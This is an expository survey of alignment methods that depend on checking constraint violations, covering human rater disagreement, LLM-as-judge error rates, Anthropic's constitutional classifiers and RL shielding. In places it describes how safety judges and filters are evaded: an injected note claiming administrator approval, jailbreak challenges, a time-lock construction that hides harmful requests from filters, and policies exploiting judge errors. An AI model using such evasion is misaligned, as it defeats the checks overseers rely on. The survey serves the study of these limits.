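# Which alignment techniques depend on cheap, exact checks for constraint violations

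## What it takes to check that a constraint was violated

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of that work relies on constraints, which specify things a system must not do. Some methods block a forbidden action just before it happens, while others train the system to avoid it or try to prove beforehand that it cannot happen. All of them need a checker, which may be a program, a learned model or a person, to tell whether a given action or output violates the constraint. Many methods have guarantees that assume the checker is fast and never wrong. A few lines of code can meet that assumption for some constraints, but nobody knows how to meet it for others.

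Suppose a company uses a language model as an agent for customer service, where it looks up orders, issues refunds and writes replies by itself. The company gives it two rules: never refund more than $500 without approval, and never humiliate a customer.

### Four properties of a check

The rules differ in whether a check can be exact, how many resources each check uses, whether the check can run before the action, and whether informed people agree on what counts as a violation.

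An exact check always gives the verdict that the constraint, as written, requires. For the refund rule, it compares one number with 500 and looks for an approval in the company's records. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give nearly the same rule, with a limit of $50, as an example of what businesses ask of their agents. More complicated rules can also have exact checks. An agent could get around the $500 limit with two refunds of $300, and the company could prevent this by capping the daily total. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a similar cap on money transfers, where a program keeps a running total for each recipient and day and refuses any transfer that would exceed the cap. Ray contrasts it with a rule against emailing personal data to anyone off an approved list. A program can check whether a recipient is on the list,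 but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgment, which can be wrong. The humiliation rule depends even more on judgment. Hong and colleagues sorted the rules of three agent test suites by whether code could enforce them, and demands about tone and persona were among those it probably could not. They also note that verifiability lies on a spectrum, so many real rules will fall between the company's two.

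The time, computation and money each check takes limit how much anyone can check. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computation, so the company can do it for every refund. Having a language model read a whole conversation takes far more computation, and a human reviewer needs minutes and has to be paid. A company that can afford human review for only one reply in a thousand can estimate how often its agent humiliates people, but can't stop it from doing so.

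Some actions cannot be undone, so checks for violations must come before them. The agent has to submit a refund as a structured request, so the amount is visible before any money moves. A program can also hold back a reply, but whether the reply is humiliating may depend on things outside it, such as who else reads the thread. Even a precise rule can be impossible to check in time. Ray proves that if every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, no check at the moment of payment can enforce the rule without also blocking agents that would have complied.

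Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as a violation. Two accountants with the same records will agree on whether a $612 refund had approval, but two experienced support managers may well disagree about whether "As I have now explained twice, the form is on the page you were looking at" is curt or a put-down. Professional training does not reliably remove such disagreements. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged whether replies to distressed users were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

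Better engineering can make a checker more accurate, faster and cheaper to run, but it can't by itself make people agree on what the checker should count as a violation. The humiliation rule differs in this respect even from the rule on personal data, where most cases have an answer that people would accept once someone pointed it out.

### Borderline cases

Philosophers call a term vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes two kinds of borderline case. A boy is a relative borderline case of "obese" if nobody can tell by looking but weighing and measuring him might settle the question. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry would settle it. Some disputes over humiliation are about relative borderline cases, and end when someone reads the earlier messages and finds that the customer and the agent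 were trading jokes. In other disputes, the managers have all the facts and still disagree.

Moral terms seem to have many absolute borderline cases. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) gives the example of saving a friend at the expense of strangers, which is permissible if the strangers are few and wrong if they are very many, though no number marks the limit. One can construct a similar series of cases for the company by softening a vicious reply one word at a time.

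The company could get an exact check by replacing the vague constraint with a precise one, but it would then be checking a different constraint. Suppose it defined a humiliating reply as one that contains a word from a list of 300 insults. A proof that no reply contains a listed word would not prove that no reply is humiliating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the riddle of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. A speaker who stipulates that "decapitate" means "remove a head" gets an answer, but to a different question. Hong and colleagues give an example from agent design, in which an airline policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code can enforce a substitute rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation", but a customer who writes "I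 want my money back" then gets nothing. Such a trade can be sensible, and Hong and colleagues treat it as an engineering decision.

Adding a third verdict of "borderline" does not solve the problem, because it is just as unclear where the borderline cases begin. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it starts. Some philosophers reject this regress. Others hold the epistemic theory, which says that a sharp line exists but we cannot find it. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts this theory among the most popular accounts. The dispute changes little for someone building a checker, because a line that nobody can find cannot be used to label test cases.

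Testing an automated judge also requires labels. The usual method is to collect several human ratings per item, merge them into one "gold" label, and count how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that an item can have more than one correct rating, in which case it has no gold label. They say raters may disagree because they read the item differently, because they slip through inattention, or because they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but the form makes them pick one. Only the slips are errors. When either answer is reasonable, a judge that disagrees with the majority has made no mistake, but the usual score counts the disagreement as one.

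### Counting a judge's errors

A learned judge is a trained model used as a checker. It can be a classifier, a language model instructed to grade, or a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers. Its miss rate is the share of real violations that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. Both rates are zero for an exact check. Most learned judges produce a score, and a case is flagged if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

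How far to trust a judge's flag depends on how common harmful outputs are, as well as on how many the judge catches and how often it flags harmless ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a judge that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest will flag 95 harmful outputs and 198 harmless ones, so only about 32 percent of its flags will be correct.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
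|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The judge misses 5 harmful outputs and raises 198 false alarms. Of its 293 flags, 95 are correct, or about a third. This happens even though the judge is decent, because acceptable outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the acceptable outputs produces more flags than a high detection rate on the harmful ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusion detection software and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system.

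*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) derives the general relation for tools that predict violent re-arrest. The likelihood ratio is the share of violations that a checker flags divided by the share of acceptable cases that it flags, here 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of a violation before any check, here 1 to 99, gives the odds that a flag is right, about 0.48 to 1. For flags to be right half the time at a 1 percent base rate, the ratio must reach 99. A judge that catches 95 percent of violations would therefore need a false alarm rate below about 0.96 percent, which fits the remark in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) that deployed classifiers must often work at false alarm rates below 1 percent. Rescaling the judge's scores does not help because, as Pollanen shows, any rescaling that keeps the order of the cases leaves the ratio at each cut-off unchanged.

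Many harms are much rarer than 1 percent. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the same judge would find about one true case in 10,000 messages and raise 200 false alarms. Prevalence also varies widely between kinds of harm, so equal failure rates can mean very different amounts of harm in use, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) stresses.

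Although there are only 5 misses against 198 false alarms, the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of outputs. If the judge's errors are independent and 1 percent of outputs are harmful, each output has a 0.05 percent chance of being harmful and getting through. Over 1,000 outputs, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000, or about 39 percent. A judge with this error rate can't support a promise that harmful outputs will never get through, though it might support a promise about how often they do.

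All of this assumed that exactly 100 outputs were harmful. Suppose informed raters disagree about another 100, and the judge flags half of those. Its miss rate stays at 5 percent if the disputed outputs count as acceptable, but rises to 27.5 percent (55 of 200) if they count as harmful. More testing will not show which rate is correct, because the judge's behavior is the same in both cases.

### Four questions for any method

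Several of the methods that depend on a checker come from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and reward. At each step the world is in some state, such as the conversation so far plus the contents of the order database. The agent takes an action, such as a refund or a reply, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to collect more reward over time. The standard mathematical description of this set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A constraint adds a condition that the agent must meet regardless of reward, such as never entering certain states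 or keeping a running total of some quantity under a limit.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe the checker that the strictest of these methods need. It is a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 if it can verify that the action is safe, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions, which lowers performance, but it must never pass an unsafe one, because a single miss breaks the safety guarantee. Where nobody can verify safety, they write, no formal claim about it is possible.

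For a constraint like the humiliation rule, a method's value therefore depends on where the checker enters, how often the method calls it, what the guarantee applies to when the checker is a learned judge, and what someone must know about that judge's errors.

The effect of a checker's error depends on where the checker is used. If it screens the agent's replies before they reach the customer, a missed violation lets one bad reply through. If its verdicts supply the reward in training, missed violations are rewarded, and the policy can learn to produce the outputs that the checker gets wrong. Both the total cost and the number of chances to err grow with the number of calls. A check that is affordable once per refund may be too expensive at every step of a long training run.

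When a learned judge replaces an exact check, the mathematical guarantee often still holds, but it applies to the judge's scores and covers the human value only so far as the two agree. A system could humiliate customers daily and still satisfy the guarantee that no reply the judge scores above 0.5 will reach a customer. Exact checks have a version of this limit as well. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks an agent's tool calls, including refunds, against formally written rules before they run. The paper describes the guarantee as relative to the reviewed rules and to trusted inputs, and it excludes harm in the text of a reply. The program could therefore hold the company's agent to the refund rule but could not stop it from humiliating customers in its replies.

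A judge's error rates have to hold for the cases it will handle in use, including those designed to fool it, so an average from a test set is not enough. When Ray inserted a short note claiming an administrator's prior approval into the text given to the judges, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. It also matters how the agent reacts to being blocked. After a first refusal, one agent may give up while another tries a new violation, even if the two behave identically when nothing blocks them and face judges with the same error rates. Records of their unblocked behaviour therefore can't be used to distinguish them. In 389 paired runs of an agent with and without a blocking judge, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only when the judge was absent and 5 that succeeded only when it was present.

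## How reliably human raters and learned judges detect harm

If no program can decide whether a reply humiliates a customer, the company has to ask people, or a model trained on what people answered. Raw percentages make both look more reliable than they are. Suppose two moderators each flag 10 percent of replies and give the same verdict on 90 percent of them. Had they flagged replies at random, they would still have agreed on 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce:

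κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The two moderators score (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends this measure to more than two raters and to graded scales. For toxic language, alpha tends to be near the middle of that range. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports 0.56 for six student annotators and lists earlier datasets with values from 0.46 to 0.64.

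### Many raters, one conversation

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to tell a careless rater from a dissenting one. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports judgments from 123 raters in the United States. Each rated the last chatbot reply in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as going suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60 percent were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

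A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five more experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of conversations, including 30 percent where the expert saw a problem and the majority did not. A judge that reproduced the crowd's majority label perfectly would therefore have a high miss rate when measured against the expert labels.

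Some disagreements between raters follow their backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for the lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate such disagreement, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

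*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a later dataset from a team that overlaps with the one behind DICES, suggests that most disagreement about harm is between people in the same demographic group. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The raters scored 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image for harm, with 20 to 30 or more raters per pair. Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24, though the team had deliberately chosen pairs that split earlier raters, so ordinary material would give a higher figure. Background predicted individual scores weakly. A randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women against men and 0.503 for the youngest raters against the oldest. Even in the most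 cohesive group, young Black raters, agreement within the group was only 1.39 times agreement with outsiders.

Raters who have all studied the same written policy seem to agree more. Five such raters had judged each of these images earlier, and *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that on average 4.09 of the five gave the same rating. If all five had chosen between two answers by tossing a coin, the larger group would average 3.44, so 4.09 is well above chance but some way short of unanimity. The raters were also agreeing about what a policy requires, so some of the consistency may come from narrowing the question, as with the list of 300 insults.

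### Carelessness or a different view

The company can retrain or replace careless raters, but that won't resolve disagreement among raters who read the reply attentively. In DICES, the 19 discarded raters were 15 percent of the pool, and Aroyo and colleagues still found a high rate of disagreement among the 104 they kept. They also write that separating sincere differences from noise needs more work. Filtering risks excluding good raters with unusual views, because they can look like bad ones. When Homan and colleagues screened a larger pool that included the DICES raters, they treated unusually frequent disagreement with others as one warning sign. They inspected the flagged raters' answers by hand before excluding 31 people, but a project with less time might skip that step.

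The clearest numbers come from *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of comments whose annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. Their initial answers were identical on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted answers they accepted as equally right as agreement, the rate was at least 72 percent on every question. Slips explain only part of this increase, since it also includes those compatible answers. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the annotators read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. Discussion therefore resolved much of the apparent disagreement on some questions, though some may have remained on every question.

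In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the causes from the DICES labels alone. They listed features of each conversation, such as "the model changes the subject", and fitted a small set of rules for each rater to predict when that rater would say "unsafe". They compared these rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot had answered well. Clearer instructions would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a hateful remark without contradicting it, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The expert labels counted both as safe, but the policy did not settle either case, and the objections were reasonable. The paper gives examples of each pattern but no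 overall shares, so it shows that all these causes are present in one well-known dataset, but not how much each contributes.

Experts, too, can disagree because they hold different views. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to mental health prompts on eight factors, using a shared rubric. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake matters most, and highest on attention-deficit disorder.

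Three people are a small sample, and an intraclass correlation also drops when the answers are of similar quality, as those from recent models may be. Neither point explains why the psychiatrists differed in a consistent direction, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a compromise that none of the three would defend. Adding raters would make the average more precise without making it anyone's considered view of what a suicidal person should be told.

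### Language models as judges

A learned judge costs far less than a psychiatrist, and in many tasks its judgments agree well with people's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported high agreement between language-model judges and people on the quality of chatbot answers, despite some biases, such as a preference for whichever answer came first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 pairwise verdicts on three benchmarks.

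| Benchmark | What the labels record | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer people preferred | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer is the chosen one of a chosen-and-rejected pair | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The best judges do very well when the labels record correctness, but no judge does well when they record taste. Part of that difference may come from the scoring. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85 percent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it, because at the chance level they give, one third, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie. If their kappa includes those pairs, trouble with ties probably explains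 much of the rest.

A judge can also be consistent but wrong. The small model Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time Norman and colleagues reran it (a reliability of 0.992), but it chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. A company that tested only whether its judge repeated its verdicts would have rated this one among the best.

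None of these benchmarks isolates harm. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of five language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 percent of a set of questions and answers about drugs and weapons. Narrower questions help. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether a reply cites the regulation it is applying. They excluded broad questions, such as whether a reply complies with all relevant securities rules. The model checks 1,000 criteria against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in under two seconds on one graphics processor, so cost need not stop a company from checking every reply.

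Language models also supplied the training labels for that checker. The labels matched the majority view of three human auditors in 61 of 69 cases, and agreement rose to 95.8 percent where the auditors were unanimous. With only 69 cases, the overall figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The higher agreement on unanimous cases is still plausible, since a model is most likely to match people where they agree with each other.

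*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result, which concerns answers obtained through attacks. The study collected four open models' answers to harmful requests under five attack methods and obtained 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 and above as harmful. It then tested four published safety judges on a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Their accuracy was mostly between 50 and 60 percent. One judge scored 45 percent on one model's answers to undisguised requests and 58 percent on another's.

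Changing the threshold did not make the judges reliable. On one model's answers, one judge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack, where chance would give 50 percent. Polling several judges did not help much either, because they tended to fail on the same answers. On some types of request, nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

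To save on labelling, the team gave people only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22 percent of that judge's flags were right (the paper prints the two percentages, 22 and 78, the wrong way round). The filter also removed all the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so a judge's accuracy on this set can be much lower than its accuracy on all answers. For example, if a judge is right on all of 9,000 obvious answers and on 55 percent of 1,000 contested ones, its overall accuracy is 95.5 percent, but it does little better than chance on the contested ones. Nobody labelled the answers that the filtering judge passed, so the study doesn't show how many of those were harmful.

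The labels are also open to question, because they record whether the model was trying to comply, so even a useless recipe counts as harmful. A judge that looked for usable instructions would be marked wrong for a defensible reading. With those qualifications, *A Coin Flip for Safety* is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to its accuracy on text that an attack has distorted. It also shows that these errors can mislead researchers, because an attack that generates thousands of answers and counts any flag as a success will collect false alarms. In one comparison, such an attack looked like the strongest until the team corrected for false alarms, and then it ranked last.

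### A filter designed around an imperfect check

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built on the assumption that its checker would make mistakes. The filter defends against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field, here mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

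The process starts with a constitution, a document in plain language that lists kinds of content the model may and may not provide. A language model uses it to write large numbers of example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and varies them by rephrasing, translating and imitating known jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The developers test on harmless conversations to see how many a given threshold would block.

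The method is quick to extend because no person has to label each example, but this also means that the classifiers learn one language model's interpretation of the constitution. Each classifier is tied to one fixed constitution, as Pitis and colleagues point out, so changing the rules requires new examples and new training.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 people tried to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none did. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the version Anthropic developed next. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, that version cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to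 run the model by 23.7 percent. In February 2025, Anthropic put it online as a public challenge with eight questions. Within a week, four of 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look innocent by itself. To save compute, a lightweight classifier screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. Part of the saving comes from probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations and so reuse work the model has already done. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the heavier classifier on every conversation, and it refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability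 and no universal jailbreak. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses similar internal classifiers to push a model back toward safe answers, with a guarantee that holds only if the learned boundary between safe and unsafe is right.

These results are good for an inexact check, and better than one would expect from the coin-flip study. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic trained its classifiers for a few narrow fields and the attacks people use there. The refusal rate is also easier to measure than the miss rate. A rate of 0.05 percent means about 500 refusals per million requests, and a company can count those and read a sample. For the miss rate against a determined attacker, there is no comparable total to divide by. Hours of failed attempts show that a jailbreak is hard to find, but the February challenge showed that this can change quickly when more people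 look.

It also helps that specialists can mostly agree on whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. The customer service company could write a constitution on humiliation and train a classifier in the same way, at a similar cost. But the training examples would reflect every disagreement between its two support managers, so even if the classifier learned them perfectly, its verdict on a disputed case would match only one manager's view.

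### Training on written principles

Some developers use written rules to train the model itself. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers under a list of principles, and its preferences replace human labels about harmlessness. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Neither method needs an exact check, because training only requires verdicts that are right often enough to push the model in the intended direction. A wrong verdict would invalidate a proof, but it usually slows training only slightly, although a model can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. The tradeoff is that neither method guarantees a limit on how often the trained model will break a rule.

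Applying exact rules to a learned judge's output does not correct the judge's errors. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model record facts about each request and answer, such as whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions. Eight fixed rules then turned those facts into a verdict. Anyone can recompute the verdict from the stored facts, which makes the labels much easier to audit than a judge's verdict alone. But if the model records the wrong facts, the rules produce the wrong verdict. The model failed to produce usable output for 8 of 200 test requests, all of them harmful requests about self-harm. A model that Lyu and Rahmani trained on such labels refused 85 percent of toxic requests, but also 41 percent of harmless requests that resembled toxic ones.

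### A cryptographic limit on filters

More data or a better model might reduce the errors described so far, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter exists. Its main theorem concerns filters that read the prompt. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

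The proof needs time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long and predictable time to solve. The classic example asks for a number r squared t times over, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Suppose n = 33 = 3 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 33, and ends at 16. The puzzle's creator can reduce the exponent here modulo (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Since 2^10 = 1,024 leaves remainder 4, the creator computes 2^4 = 16. With large primes and a large t, the creator still needs only moments, while anyone without the primes needs t steps that, as far as anyone knows, more computers cannot speed up.

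Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to lock a harmful request. A language model writes text by choosing randomly between possible next words. The construction replaces these random choices with the locked request, which looks just as random, so the resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The special model in the proof recovers the locked request from the words, takes the time to solve the puzzle, and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from ordinary text.

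If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, the same idea defeats even filters with much more time, up to any polynomial in the input's length. A related theorem covers filters that read the output. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. A similar limit applies to filters that can rewrite a prompt before passing it on, if watermarks exist that survive the rewriting.

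All of this rests on assumptions that cryptographers find plausible but have not proved. Quantum computers would break the puzzle based on primes, though newer puzzles may withstand them. The larger gap is between the model in the proof and any model a company would deploy. The theorem establishes that some model can defeat the filters, but Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct, which they designed to decode hidden messages, may be contrived. We therefore can't use the theorem to infer a particular filter's miss rate on a model that wasn't designed that way.

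The prompt theorem also involves hiding only the request. If the model writes out dangerous instructions in plain words, an output filter can read them, and Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is easy whenever harm is easy to recognize. Their output theorem therefore requires harm that no efficient procedure can detect from the text. Complicated plans with delayed consequences might qualify, but weapon recipes mostly don't. Anthropic's newer filter also reads the model's activations, so a theorem about filters that treat the model as a black box doesn't cover it, though that doesn't prove the filter works.

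Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in practice. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that experts had considered only theoretical. The paper's theorems matter most to someone who has to vouch for a model that a stranger trained, such as a regulator or a company buying from a supplier it does not trust. They would want a filter that works whatever is inside the model, but under these assumptions no efficient external filter can guarantee that.

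## Shielding: blocking actions that could lead to a violation

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's action when the action could lead to a violation, including one several steps later. It has to act earlier than a filter on a model's replies, which can check a finished reply and still prevent harm by holding it back. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, while everything still looks fine, because detecting that it has gone over comes too late to prevent the fall. The cliff example comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which describes how to compute a shield from a written rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings.

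### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

A small water tank illustrates each step. Once a second, an agent sets the tank's inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 or 1. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 when it is closed. The tank must never run dry or reach 10 litres. The agent must also keep the valve open for at least two seconds after opening it, to limit wear.

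The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step", F means "at some point" and U means "until". The rule for the tank is:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 10) ∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open)

The last part means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it is also open at the step after that. Shields of this kind enforce only safety rules, which are rules for which every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. The rule against overflow is a safety rule, but the earlier rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is not, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later.

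A program then translates the formula into a safety automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time, stores only the information needed to check the rule, and moves to an error state when a violation occurs. For the tank, the automaton tracks whether the valve is closed, has just opened, or has been open long enough to be allowed to close.

The designer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action. For the tank, these are the possible inflows and outflows. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as how much energy the tank's heater uses. It must include every relevant event that can happen, though it may also include some that never do.

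The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. The agent chooses the valve setting, the environment chooses the flows as if it were trying to cause a violation, and the agent wins if the error state never occurs. With nine acceptable levels and three valve conditions, the game has 27 situations. The winning region contains those from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with all 27 and repeatedly deletes any situation in which no available action is certain to lead to one that remains, until nothing changes. It deletes two, those in which the valve has just opened and the level is 8 or 9. Neither breaks the rule, but the valve must stay open for another second, and 2 more litres would make the tank overflow.

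The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in the winning region:

| Valve | Level in litres | Allowed next setting |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open |
| Closed | 2–5 | Either |
| Closed | 6–9 | Closed |
| Just opened | 1–7 | Open |
| Open for at least two seconds | 1 | Open |
| Open for at least two seconds | 2–7 | Either |
| Open for at least two seconds | 8–9 | Closed |

The shield has to check states that the tank has not yet reached. If the valve opens at 6 litres, the level one second later is at most 8, so a program that checked only one step ahead would find no violation. But by then the valve has to stay open, and the level can reach 10. A checker that examined only what had already happened, however exact, would find nothing wrong until the tank overflowed.

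Alshiekh and colleagues give an example with a larger tank. The tank has a limit of 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. That game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

They prove that the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action, as long as the environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it forbids an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then produce a violation whatever the agent did next. These results don't depend on how the agent learns, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands. The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent proposes it.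 In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Once the program has solved the game, checking an action takes little more than a table lookup. But the table is reliable only if the labels and the abstraction are accurate. If the tank's gauge reads one litre low, the shield treats a true level of 6 as 5 and allows the valve to open, so the tank can overflow even though the logic is correct. The tank can also overflow if the abstraction omits a pressure surge that delivers 4 litres in a second. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent counts as having won the game as soon as the environment leaves the abstraction, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

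### Facts that come with probabilities

In a car, a labelling function turns camera images into facts such as "there is an obstacle in front". If this function is a neural network, it can get the facts wrong, and a shield that treats them as certain will block or allow actions based on those errors.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, let the network attach a probability to each fact. In their example, the network puts the probability of an obstacle in front at 0.8, and a written rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield then adjusts how often the agent takes each action:

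π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

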